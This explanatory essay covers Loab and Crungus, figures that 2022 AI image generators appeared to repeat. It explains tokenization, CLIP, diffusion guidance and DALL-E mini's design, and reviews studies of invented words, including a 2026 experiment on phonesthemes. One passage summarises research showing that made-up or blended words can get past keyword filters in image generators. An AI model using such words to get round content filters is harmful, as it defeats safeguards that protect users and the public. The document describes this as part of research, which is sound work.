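# Loab and Crungus: how two figures from AI image generators became legends

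## What image generators did with a prompt in 2022

Loab and Crungus are two figures that turned up in pictures from AI image generators in 2022, and that people online soon described as creatures living inside the software. According to Waite (2022), in *Loab*, a feature for the magazine Dazed, the artist and musician Steph Maj Swanson made the first pictures of Loab, an older woman with long dark hair and red triangles on her cheeks, in April of that year. On 18 June the comedian and streamer Guy Kelly posted nine pictures of what looked like one ogre. They had come from the free generator Craiyon, then still widely known as DALL-E Mini, after he typed in "Crungus", a word that he had made up, as TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon* recounts. Swanson told the story of Loab on 6 September, in a Twitter thread under her handle Supercomposite. Loab is therefore the older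 picture and Crungus the older story. (Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2023), in *'Haunted' AI*, a conference paper from Melbourne, date the thread to 7 September, probably because it was already past midnight there.)

Most of the well-known image generators of 2022 were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Craiyon, Boris Dayma's re-creation of OpenAI's first DALL-E, had a different design, which *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* describes. Swanson has never named the program she used to make Loab. Pfefferkorn and Sunde discuss Loab as the product of a diffusion model, which is likely for the time but unconfirmed.

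### From words to a picture

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In CLIP, an OpenAI model whose parts or methods went into several generators of the period, the list has 49,152 entries (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). A common word usually has its own entry, but an invented word doesn't, so the program splits it into shorter pieces that do. The program has no step for rejecting meaningless words. Any string of letters yields tokens, which go on to the next stage like any others.

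The text encoder turns the words of a prompt into numbers. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each produces a list of numbers. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, the task was to pick out the true pairings from more than a billion possible ones. Training adjusted both encoders so that the lists for a true pair became similar and the lists for mismatched pairs became dissimilar. After training, the words "a corgi" and a photograph of a corgi have similar lists, although nobody wrote a rule for what a corgi looks like.

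Generators use such an encoder in different ways. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder directly, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI launched in April 2022, adds an intermediate stage, described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022). One network turns the caption into the numbers that CLIP might give to a fitting picture, and a second, the decoder, makes a picture from those numbers.

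*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), which presents the OpenAI system that came before DALL-E 2, describes a way to generate pictures by removing noise. During training, the researchers added noise to real pictures and taught a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with random values, uses the network to predict the noise in them, removes some of it, and repeats. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, cites an earlier model that needed between 25 and 1,000 such rounds.

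A seed is the number that fixes the random values. If the prompt, model and settings stay the same, reusing a seed reproduces the same picture, and changing it produces a new one. Researchers use this to make comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, hold the seed fixed across a row of pictures so that the differences between them come from the change they made rather than from chance.

What ties the emerging picture to the prompt is guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised the version that became standard, and according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026) GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted it. In each round the network makes its prediction twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. (Nichol and colleagues prepared GLIDE for this by blanking out 20% of the captions in an extra stretch of training.)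 The gap between the two predictions is the difference that the prompt makes, and the program exaggerates it:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + s\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

The guided prediction is the unprompted prediction plus a scale, $s$, times the difference the prompt makes. Here $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the prediction with the empty prompt and $\epsilon_{c}$ is the prediction with the prompt $c$. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the program uses the prompted prediction, and above 1 it overshoots that prediction. Suppose that for one spot in the picture the unprompted prediction is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3. At a scale of 3, which Nichol and colleagues used for some of their published samples, the guided value is 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, well above both predictions. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w$, where $s =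 1 + w$.) A negative prompt weight, which Swanson wrote as "::-1", is an instruction to push the picture away from the words.

Overshooting makes pictures crisper and closer to the prompt, but less varied. Ho and Salimans illustrate the general effect of guidance with three overlapping clouds of points, each standing for one class of picture. As guidance grows stronger, each cloud moves away from the other two and most of its points gather in a smaller region. Pictures made from one prompt under strong guidance therefore resemble one another more than the training pictures for the same words do. Some of the sameness that startled people in 2022 came from a setting that the makers had chosen because users preferred the results.

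### A space without inhabitants

The lists of numbers that stand for pictures can also serve as positions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Ramesh and colleagues worked with lists of 1,024 numbers, so each list fixes a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Nobody can draw that space, but distance and direction in it still have exact meanings. A space of numerical descriptions like this, where similar things lie near each other, is called a latent space. Rombach and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for a compressed form of the picture itself. Shrinking each side by a factor of 8, for example, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64. The program removes the noise on the small grid, and a decoder then computes the full-size picture from it. People who placed Loab in "the latent space" mostly meant a map of concepts, which is closer to CLIP's latent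 space.

Swanson explained it to Waite in just that way. Related ideas cluster on the map, and a prompt such as "Marlon Brando" tells the program to walk towards the Brando area. This is a fair account of the distances, but a map shows things that are already there, and a point in latent space has nothing at it except its coordinates. An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues makes this easy to see. They took the numbers for two different pictures, moved in small steps from one list to the other, and had the decoder compute a picture at every step. Blends came out all along the way, at points where nobody had ever put a picture. The colour picker in a drawing program works much the same: every position gives a colour, similar colours are neighbours, and no one supposes that a particular shade of teal was living there until somebody clicked on it. (A network can memorise some of its training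 pictures closely enough to reproduce them. Even then the copy comes out of the network's internal settings, and there is no picture waiting at an address.)

Calling latent space a "place" suggests that something found there already existed and might come out. Loab's own website, as quoted by Pfefferkorn and Sunde, puts her home "in the outer reaches of the latent space", and Schroeder's Daily Dot headline, *Loab is 'an emergent island in the latent space.'*, repeated Swanson's phrase for her. It is more accurate to say that one model computes a picture of a red-cheeked woman when it gets certain numbers. If a wide range of numbers leads to her, "island" is a reasonable description of how the model behaves.

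Each model has its own latent space, as Pfefferkorn and Sunde point out, so the phrase "the latent space" is misleading. Training fixes the coordinates, and a different network trained on different pictures ends up with a different arrangement. A list of numbers that produces Loab in one generator may therefore produce something unrelated in another. A figure found in one model need not exist in another, but it might, because generators can share an encoder and their makers collected pictures from the same internet.

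An image prompt is a picture given to the generator as input, in place of words or alongside them. DALL-E 2, for example, can compute the CLIP numbers of a picture and decode them into new pictures, starting from fresh noise. The results keep the subject and style of the original but vary in the details. Mixing the numbers of two pictures produces a cross between them. Swanson did a lot of this kind of crossing with Loab, often using the output of one round as the input for the next.

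### Attractors and cryptids

An attractor is a kind of picture that many different starting points or prompts lead to. Researchers have found clear examples, mostly in loops. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes one with a program that turns horses into zebras and back. After 200 round trips, the pictures tended to have settled into templates of stripes and texture, with the template depending on the starting picture. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau built a larger loop, in which one model made a picture from a text, a second described the picture, and the first made a new picture from the description. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that the loops ended in city views, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, however varied the opening prompts. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe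 them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* adds that the drift appeared with four image generators and four captioning models and took about 100 rounds to settle. Several hundred rounds later, a loop would sometimes jump to another motif.

These experiments show that attractors exist and that several models can share them. Hintze attributes much of the effect to the training pictures, which contain a lot of whatever people like to photograph. The experiments support Loab less than they may seem to, because both loops ran without a person picking favourites between rounds, which Swanson was free to do, and they ended in stripes and in pleasant scenery. Neither experiment tested what happens when someone types a single prompt once, as Kelly did.

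People used two older words, "cryptid" and "creepypasta", to describe figures like Loab. A cryptid is a creature said to exist without accepted evidence; PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'* gives Bigfoot and the Loch Ness Monster as examples. A digital cryptid, here, is a figure said to live inside an image model. The comparison is reasonable because Bigfoot too is known only through sightings, which are hard to refute. A creepypasta is a horror story written for readers to copy and pass on online, often told as if it were true (the name plays on "copypasta", a text pasted from forum to forum). Both labels can apply to Loab, since "cryptid" refers to a figure in the software and "creepypasta" to the thread about her. Swanson opened that thread by calling it a true horror story, but about a week later told Waite that "Loab isn't really haunted,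 of course".

Another possible explanation is apophenia, the habit of seeing a meaningful pattern, or an agent, in material that does not contain one, as with faces in clouds. Within days of the thread, the journalist Max Read suspected something similar in *Loab an AI horror story*, though he did not use the word. He attributed part of the thread's effect to "motivated pattern-matching" and noticed that many of the frightening pictures did not look much like Loab. A recurring figure may therefore be an attractor in the model or a resemblance that viewers supply, and viewers cannot always tell which from the pictures alone.

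### Three questions for a recurring figure

Researchers can check whether a figure such as Loab or Crungus recurs across independent seeds and in other models, and who chose the pictures that the public saw.

The easiest check is to run the same model and prompt with a few dozen new seeds and count how often the figure appears. Reusing one seed adds no evidence, since the program would return the identical picture. Image prompts also spoil the count, because a picture of Loab used as input already contains the figure. A fair count also needs a comparison. The prompt "malamute" will produce a malamute nearly every time, and guidance will make the dogs look alike, but it would be odd for a particular face to keep returning when the prompt does not describe it. By Waite's account, Loab first appeared as a set of four pictures from one prompt. That is some evidence, but the sample is small, and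 outsiders cannot repeat the run without knowing which program made the pictures.

If the figure keeps appearing over many seeds, testing other models can show whether the cause is specific to one of them. Its absence elsewhere would suggest a peculiarity of one network, not that the original pictures were fake. If it does appear elsewhere, the result is harder to interpret. Two generators that both use CLIP's text encoder can inherit the same quirk from it, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between models with separate encoders. Even when the encoders are separate, overlapping training pictures are a more likely cause than a creature that got from one system into the other.

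Viewers can easily forget that someone chose the pictures they see, though researchers were already disclosing such choices before 2022. Nichol and colleagues label the pictures at the front of the GLIDE paper as selected samples and direct readers to grids of random ones. When they compare GLIDE with the first DALL-E, they state that each DALL-E picture was the best of 256, as ranked by a CLIP model, and that they did not select GLIDE's pictures this way. A Twitter thread has no such labels. If a face turns up in one picture out of twenty, a person who makes a thousand pictures has about fifty of that face, and posting only those makes it seem to appear every time. Journalists then choose from the artist's selection. Read, unusually, admitted this, telling his subscribers that he had picked the pictures in his newsletter "for maximal Loabness".

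## Crungus: one invented word typed into Craiyon

Guy Kelly posted his Crungus pictures as a screenshot, so his followers saw all nine that the website had returned rather than a selection. They were mostly close-ups of a hairy, ogre-like man with prominent teeth. Arti's Analytics Insight article, *Google’s AI Finds the Scary ‘Crungus’ that Humans are Yet to Discover*, reproduces what he wrote with them. He said he really didn't like how similar the pictures were, given that he had made the word up. He asked, "Why are they all the same man?" and whether he had discovered "a secret cryptid".

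In a second post, Kelly blamed a missing word in the first on his fear of the Crungus. He said he had found nothing like it on Google, and wondered whether it was real now because of him, or whether the government had one "and the AI knows". The posts read as jokes about something that had really surprised him. The story included a cryptid from the first post, before any journalist had written about it.

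Kelly then tried the prompt "Crungus warning", which according to TweakTown produced the same demonic figure, now sometimes in dark clothing. Anyone with a browser could check his claim for free. People in the replies tried the word themselves, added settings to it and got related figures. Adding a setting was already a running joke with DALL-E mini. Know Your Meme's *DALL-E mini / Craiyon* lists trail camera footage, courtroom sketches and Funko Pop dolls among the favourites of early June. The company Aya Data later wrote on its blog that readers would also get the "hairy goat man" if they typed "Crungus" into Craiyon.

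In September, Kelly told New Scientist that he had been looking for made-up words that would produce a clear image. That makes the result much less surprising, because someone who keeps trying invented words until one works will probably find one, and has little reason to post the failures. Neither Arti nor TweakTown mentions how many words Kelly tried before Crungus.

### From a word to 256 codes

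Boris Dayma and a group of volunteers built DALL-E mini in July 2021, at a community event run by Google Cloud and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their Weights & Biases report, *DALL-E Mini Explained*, puts the model at about 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 27 times fewer than OpenAI's DALL-E, and the final training run at under $200. Google lent the hardware, but the AI was not Google's, contrary to Arti's headline. Know Your Meme dates the first version to April 2022, nine months too late. By that spring Dayma was training a larger version, DALL-E Mega. DALL-E mini became Craiyon in June 2022, after the old name had led people to credit OpenAI with the pictures. Brandwatch, a social media analytics company, described the confusion at the time.

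DALL-E mini does not start from noise. It treats a picture as a grid of 16 by 16 cells and fills each cell with one code from a list of 16,384. A code stands for a small patch of shape and texture. The program works in three stages:

1. A text encoder, taken from a language model called BART, turns the prompt into numbers.
2. A decoder uses those numbers to predict the codes, one cell after another. For each cell it gives every code on the list a probability, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The draw then counts as part of the input for the next cell.
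3. A separate network, a VQGAN, paints the 256 codes as a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

The second stage decides what the picture will show. In symbols, the probability of a whole grid of codes $z_1, \dots, z_{256}$ for a text $t$ is

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_{256}\mid t)=\prod_{i=1}^{256}P(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},\,t)$$

Each factor is the probability of one code, given the text and all the codes before it. If the cells so far contain a forehead and heavy brows, codes for eyes become likely in the row below. With 16,384 codes and 256 cells there are about $10^{1079}$ possible grids, nearly all of which would look like nonsense. A prompt makes a tiny share of them likely, and the model draws at random from that share. Two pictures from one prompt can therefore look alike without being copied from anything. *DALL·E Mega*, Dayma's training journal on Weights & Biases, shows that the larger model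 kept this design, taking in up to 64 text tokens and producing 256 image codes.

The model learned these probabilities from pictures with captions. *DALL·E mini*, an archived and slightly fuller copy of the 2021 report, names three public collections that together supplied about 15 million of them. For the version that went viral, *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* gives 30 million, filtered to remove sexual and violent imagery. The program doesn't search the web for a Crungus when somebody asks for one, though TweakTown's description of it as scraping the internet and creating images from a prompt could suggest that it does. It can put together a face from features it learned from pictures with thousands of other captions. That face need not appear on any web page, which makes Kelly's fruitless Google search less puzzling.

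Kelly had asked whether the Crungus was real now because of him, but his post had no part in other people getting the ogre. They got it because they were using the same model. In *More Amazing Results from DALL-E 2 and an Open Source Clone*, a forum thread from that summer, one participant asked whether such software learns from users' requests. Another replied that training fixes the network's internal settings, and that changing them takes another round of training. Dayma's team did replace the model behind the website with newer versions as training went on, but it trained them on existing collections of pictures, not on visitors' prompts.

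### Nine pictures out of how many?

The website did not show every picture it made. Random draws vary in quality, so Dayma's team added a last step in which CLIP scores how well each picture fits the prompt and the program keeps the best. For the samples in its 2021 report, the team generated 128 pictures per prompt and kept eight.

The public demo worked on the same principle. Pedro Cuenca, who ran its servers, described them in *The Infrastructure Behind Serving DALL·E Mini*, which Weights & Biases lists under 16 June, two days before Kelly's post. The first version of the demo made several pictures per prompt, scored them with CLIP and returned the best nine. A later version made 16 per prompt when the servers were busy, 32 when only two requests came in together, and 64 for a single request. Cuenca's team then doubled each server's capacity to 128 pictures at once, but he does not give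 the number per prompt afterwards. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* also describes the ranking, as does *Composition and Deformance* (2023), a study that used DALL-E mini to measure how easily texts can be pictured. Kelly's nine pictures were therefore almost certainly chosen from a larger batch, though its size is unknown. Cuenca recorded about 2,000 requests a minute around that time, so 16 is a better guess than 64.

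The batch size matters because it limits how much ranking can change a grid. In the extreme case, CLIP would rank every ogre ahead of every other picture. Filling the grid would then take nine ogres, which is 56% of a batch of 16, 14% of a batch of 64 and 7% of a batch of 128. If the batch was 16, ranking may have removed a few other pictures, but the ogre must still have been the most common result. If it was 128, the grid could have shown only ogres even if the model drew something else nine times out of ten.

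CLIP scores each picture against the word, not against the other pictures, using its own text encoder, which was trained on different captions than BART was. The selected pictures look alike only if the pictures that score well for "Crungus" also resemble one another. The grid therefore depends on both the network that generated the ogres and CLIP, which at least did not filter them out.

Another setting should also have made pictures from the same prompt more alike. Hugging Face's page for DALL-E Mega lists "super conditioning" among the improvements over the smaller model. This is another name for guidance, which DALL-E Mega applies to the probabilities of codes and a diffusion model applies to predicted noise.

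According to the 2021 report, the model does not draw people properly. The developers trained the VQGAN for about 20 extra hours to improve faces, with little success, and suspected mode collapse, in which a network falls back on a narrow range of outputs. The report covers the smaller model, and Kelly's grid probably came from the larger one, but smeared faces were common in DALL-E mini pictures from June 2022. A smeared face looks monstrous more easily than a sharp one and lacks the details that help people tell two men apart, so blur may partly explain why Kelly's nine pictures seem to show the same man.

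### What the grid is evidence of

Some evidence remains after all those deductions. The program made separate random draws for each of the nine pictures, so they count as nine attempts. Other people repeated the experiment and got the same sort of creature. It is fair to conclude that the word "Crungus" consistently steered this model towards a hairy ogre. The grid does not support the further claim that the ogre was there before Kelly typed the word.

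Any word with strong associations gives consistent pictures. If Kelly had typed "goblin", he would probably have got nine small creatures with pointed ears and bad teeth, most of them green, and he wouldn't have posted them. People would have seen nine different goblins, because they know that goblins are a kind of creature. They knew of no kind of creature called a "Crungus", so they took nine similar faces for portraits of one individual. The capital letter may have helped. A participant in the forum thread suggested that the software had drawn a character because "Crungus" looks like a proper noun.

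The reports of June 2022 don't compare the Crungus with Craiyon's images for "goblin". A grid of those, ideally next to a few other invented words, would have quickly made the point. The closest evidence is *CrAIyon*, an informal account by a user who spent several days with the site. It describes a program that seemed to have "go-tos" and a repeating sensibility across different requests, though it never seemed to produce the same picture twice. By that description, the Crungus had an unusually good name but was otherwise typical of Craiyon's output.

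The name was not entirely new. Arti found several definitions on Urban Dictionary, where users explain slang. Most are about the dirt that collects under fingernails, and one of these derives the word from "crud" and "fungus". Someone who replied to Kelly pointed to a hidden monster called Crungus in the 2001 game *Carnivores Ice Age* and suggested that the model had picked up memes about it. TweakTown thinks the monster's design goes back to the Cacodemon from *Doom*. The monster is a weak explanation for Kelly's pictures, because a Cacodemon is a floating ball with one eye, and nobody has shown that the training data included pictures of the game's monster labelled with its name.

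In the older uses, one person chose "crungus" as a word for filth and another chose it as a monster's name. The participant who noticed the capital letter heard "grungy" and "crunch" in it. English speakers seem to agree, roughly, on what sort of thing a crungus ought to be, and a network trained on millions of English captions could have absorbed the same associations from words that sound or look similar. Researchers have since tested this with other invented words under controlled conditions. Kelly has favoured a software error as the most likely explanation, though "error" is an odd term for it because the program treated "crungus" like any other word.

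### The same word in other generators

Some people replying to Kelly tried "Crungus" in other generators, but neither Arti nor TweakTown reports what they got. The clearest written result comes from *Help me understand "Crungus" and "Loab"*, a Straight Dope message board thread that must date from September 2022 or later, since it discusses Loab. One participant ran the prompt "crungus, artstation" in Stable Diffusion on a home computer and got various creepy monsters, none of which looked like the ones from Craiyon.

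The second generator seems to have produced a monster too, but not the same man. That would fit a word with unpleasant associations, which each model turns into a different creature. It is hard to reconcile with a single being that lives in "the AI" and appears wherever someone uses its name.

The trial is weak, though. ArtStation is a site where artists who work on games and films show their portfolios, and it is full of monsters, so the second half of the prompt could have produced the creepiness on its own. Running "crungus" alone, or another invented word followed by "artstation", would have separated the effects of the two halves. The generators were also not fully independent, because Stable Diffusion processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP had also ranked the pictures on Craiyon's website.

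Participants in the thread also tried other words. One guessed that the software was blending "Krampus", the horned demon of Alpine Christmas customs, with "Chungus", from Big Chungus, a meme of a fat Bugs Bunny. Another answered that the model was more likely responding to parts of the word that it associated with monsters, and reported that "chungus" produced fat rabbits in many styles, none of which really looked like Big Chungus.

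A third participant tried another nonsense word, "toogiewhuffle", and got bottles of what others in the thread took for sauce. When somebody else typed it into Midjourney, a commercial image generator, the result looked like a castle growing out of a massive tree. The two runs produced different subjects, whereas "crungus" had produced monsters both times. Two words are too few to conclude much from, but the difference is what one would expect if some invented words have stronger associations than others.

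A second version of Craiyon came out in 2023. Users have claimed that typing "Crungus" into it no longer produces the ogre, but no published comparison supports the claim.

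## Why invented words give consistent pictures

Image generators' responses to gibberish were already in the news when Kelly posted his nine ogres. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed that OpenAI's generator had developed words of its own. Giannis Daras, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, announced the finding in a Twitter thread that was widely known by 31 May, 18 days before the Crungus post.

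### Birds, bugs and two farmers

When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL-E 2 usually produced gibberish. Daras and Dimakis copied the gibberish and used it as a new prompt. In their main example, they typed "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and got a picture with several nonsense words. One of these, "Vicootes", produced pictures of vegetables when they typed it by itself. Another, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced birds. They ran the farmers prompt again and got "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs or pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. A string from a picture of two whales talking about food produced seafood.

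They also combined the strings. "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" sometimes gave pictures of birds eating bugs. When they put the bird string into prompts for different art styles, it sometimes gave flying insects instead.

The evidence is much stronger for the claim that certain nonsense strings steer the model steadily towards one subject than for the claim that the writing in the pictures is a vocabulary, so that the farmers' subtitles really do mention vegetables and birds. The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He explained that DALL-E 2 pieces letter shapes together without the precision needed for spelling, and that the "secret words" come out different every time, which makes them hard to regard as a vocabulary.

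Benjamin Hilton, another researcher, put the bug string into longer prompts. Adding "3D render" produced undersea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. Adding "cartoons" produced grandmothers, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. The English word "bugs" would normally still produce bugs with either addition. Hilton's best guess was random chance, but he conceded that it was "definitely weird" that the bird string produced birds every time.

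The way Daras and Dimakis found their strings makes his guess easier to understand. They write that their method doesn't always work and that robust examples are hard to find, but that they could usually find a suitable word with some selection and by trying different texts. Kelly searched for a made-up word with a clear image in much the same way. With enough attempts, somebody could find the bird string by luck, but luck doesn't explain why the string kept working afterwards.

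Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP's text encoder turns "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into a list of numbers close to the list for "bird". The rest of the program would then draw birds, because those numbers are all it gets from the prompt. They could not check this, since they could only send prompts to DALL-E 2 and look at the results. They later presented the paper under the same title at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

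The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* noted that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family of birds. It also noted that deleting single letters from the gibberish changed the pictures in very specific ways, which suggests that the exact spelling matters. Shoemaker, discussing "Vicootes", warns against treating such strings as keys to a secret code, because these models learn from tokens rather than words.

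### Words made to order

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) examines how CLIP's tokenizer splits the bird string. "Apoploe" shares its first tokens with the names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae (the weavers). *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* suggests that the split may be "apo", "plo" and "e". On this account, the string produces pictures of birds because captions contain scientific names that start the same way. Millière thinks this may explain at least part of the effect.

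He then built nonsense words for subjects chosen in advance, which was more useful than collecting accidents. He was interested in security. A filter that blocks a list of forbidden words won't catch a newly invented word.

Millière's first method, macaronic prompting, joins pieces of words from several languages. The Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds are "uccelli", "oiseaux", "Vögel" and "pájaros". Joining "ucc", "oise", "gel" and "jaros" gives "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 produces pictures of birds from it. The pieces don't have to match the tokenizer's divisions, since "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", which he made by cutting the words freely, worked just as well. He made similar words for butterflies, rabbits, cliffs, firefighters and even exasperation.

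In evocative prompting, the second method, the new word only has to look like a certain kind of word, and its pieces don't need to mean anything. "Vacyloraxin" looks like the name of a medicine, and DALL-E 2 drew pictures to match. "Woldenbüchel" produced pictures of villages that could be in Germany or Austria. Invented Latin names produced living things, and Millière could steer the results by including bits of English in the names. "Scariosus ferocianensis" produced scorpions and other creepy-crawlies, while "cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals.

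Some of this also held for DALL-E mini, the program that produced the Crungus. Millière tried the prompt "A very creepooky person" (from "creepy" and "spooky") in both DALL-E mini and DALL-E 2. "Crungus" could be a similar blend, since the Urban Dictionary entry derives it from "crud" and "fungus". It also ends like a Latin species name.

An invented word can consistently produce one subject in one model and a different subject in another. "Farpapmaripterling" gives butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, which learned from different pictures than DALL-E 2 and whose BART tokenizer may split words differently from CLIP's. "Voiscellpajaraux" gives houses in DALL-E mini, perhaps because both the word and the houses look French. An invented word can also produce a subject that its inventor never intended, as happened to Kelly.

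Millière labels one large set of his pictures as not cherry-picked, which most people sharing such pictures that summer didn't do. But he doesn't report how often each word worked or how many words he discarded, and he didn't compare his words with random strings. His examples show that a person can build such words on purpose, but it would take a controlled experiment to measure how much better they work than random strings.

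### Crungus in pieces

CLIP's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding. To build its list of tokens, a program starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large body of text, and adds the joined pair to the list. It then counts again, treating the joined pair as one unit, and repeats this until the list is full. To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from the letters and applies the joins in the order the program made them.

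Suppose, for illustration, that a small tokenizer has learned four joins that apply to "crungus": u + s, u + n, un + g and c + r. It would proceed like this:

1. c · r · u · n · g · u · s
2. c · r · u · n · g · us
3. c · r · un · g · us
4. c · r · ung · us
5. cr · ung · us

No more joins apply, so the word goes to the text encoder as three tokens. The real tokenizers have tens of thousands of joins and may split the word elsewhere, for example into "crun" and "gus". Published accounts of the Crungus don't give the actual split for either CLIP or BART.

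Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divides the word in the same three places, though by sound and not with a tokenizer. He lists real words that share each part:

| Part | Real words that contain it |
|---|---|
| cr- | crash, crush, crumble |
| -ung- | grungy, fungus, dungeon |
| -us | fungus, cactus, octopus |

The words in that table readily suggest a dirty, rough, living thing, and "fungus" alone supplies five of the seven letters in "crungus". But if "crash", as a common word, is a single token and "crungus" starts with the token "cr", the text encoder receives those two tokens as different numbers, with no sign of the shared letters. Any association with crashing would have to come indirectly, through rarer words and misspellings that the tokenizer does break up. Apodidae is a better example of how pieces of a word might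 carry meaning, because CLIP's tokenizer does split it.

Researchers also haven't settled how much meaning each piece of a word carries in better-studied systems. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) describes earlier evidence as mixed on whether tokenization affects how leading language models represent meaning. Haslett tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on Chinese characters, where characters that share a meaningful component often begin with the same token. This is a good test for text, but it did not involve generating images.

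### Fraser's 354 strings

Fraser ran a controlled experiment, which he called the Crungus hunt, as the second of two studies in a February 2026 preprint. It was based on phonesthemes, clusters of sounds that appear in many words with related meanings, such as "gl-" in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter", or "sn-" in "snout", "sniff" and "sneeze". Fraser reasoned that if "Crungus" gives consistent pictures because its sounds have such associations, other words built from phonesthemes should too.

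He took ten beginnings (such as "cr-", "sl-" and "thr-"), ten middles ("-ung-", "-udge-", "-ash-") and eight endings ("-us", "-oid", "-ix"), and combined them. After removing real words and anything outside five to nine letters, he had 200 candidates. He added 100 random pronounceable strings, such as "diwoz" and "babij", 50 strings of consonants, such as "nkblq", and four words with known associations: "goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "crungus" itself.

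Fraser gave each of the 354 strings to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the form "a snudgeoid" and made 16 pictures of it, using the same 16 seeds every time. That came to 5,664 pictures. He then had CLIP turn every picture into a list of numbers and looked up, for each one, the picture with the most similar list among all the others. Purity@1 is the share of a string's pictures whose nearest neighbour came from the same string:

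$$\text{Purity@1}(S)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{nearest neighbour of } x_i \text{ came from } S\,\right]$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{16}$ are the pictures made from string $S$, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If 5 of the 16 pictures of "a snudgeoid" have another picture from that set as their nearest neighbour, the score is 5/16, or 0.3125.

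| Group | Strings | Mean | Median | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from phonesthemes | 200 | 0.371 | 0.3125 | 7 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known associations | 4 | 0.672 | 0.6875 | 1 |

The typical built word had 5 of its 16 pictures next to a sibling, compared with one for the typical random string. The difference between the two means is 0.55 standard deviations, a medium effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly picked built word would score higher than a random string about 65% of the time, though the actual scores are more lopsided. Fraser puts the probability of chance producing a gap this wide, with samples of this size, at about 1 in 100,000.

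Each picture had 15 siblings among 5,663 others, so random neighbours would give an average score under 0.003. Strings of bare consonants, at the bottom of the table, averaged about fifty times that. Their median was 0, however, so at least half had no picture next to a sibling, and a minority of strings produced the entire average. Some meaningless strings therefore seem to push the model in a consistent direction, but the typical string of consonants showed no sign of this. Reusing seeds probably makes the scores conservative, since two pictures that start from the same noise can resemble each other even if their prompts differ.

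### What separated the groups?

The built words are generally longer than the random ones, although Fraser writes that the phonesthemes are the only systematic difference. By his own description, the random strings follow three patterns of consonants and vowels, of three, four and five letters, while the built words have five to nine letters. A longer word usually gives the text encoder more tokens and has more room for a piece that means something, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of suggestive sounds from the effect of length.

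Another difficulty is that some of the built words contain real ones. Fraser removed strings that were dictionary words, but not strings that only contained one. Of the 100 combinations of his ten beginnings and ten middles, more than 20 are ordinary English words, including "skunk", "sloth", "sludge", "broom" and "drunk". Strings of three to five letters, such as "diwoz", rarely contain such obvious words. A generator that draws skunks for "skunkoid" would raise the average for phonesthemes without responding to sound.

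There is some evidence against making too much of this. The beginning "sl-" forms a real word with eight of the ten middles, yet words that start with it averaged only 0.324, below the average for the whole group. The beginning with the highest average was "cr-", at 0.473, and it forms few real words. This fits Fraser's idea, since Crungus starts with "cr-" and its ending, "-us", was among the best at 0.445. But each average comes from about 20 words whose scores vary widely, so the order could easily change in a second run.

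Fraser is less careful about the endings. The 25 words ending in "-ix" averaged 0.295, the lowest of the eight endings. He still calls "-ix" arguably the strongest single phonestheme in the data, because one of those words produced a character in the style of the Asterix comics.

### Three confirmed cryptids

A perfect score means that all 16 pictures had a sibling as their nearest neighbour. Fraser searched for outside meanings of every nonsense string with a perfect score and kept only those that seemed to have none. He called these "confirmed cryptids", meaning new figures that the model had made from sound alone.

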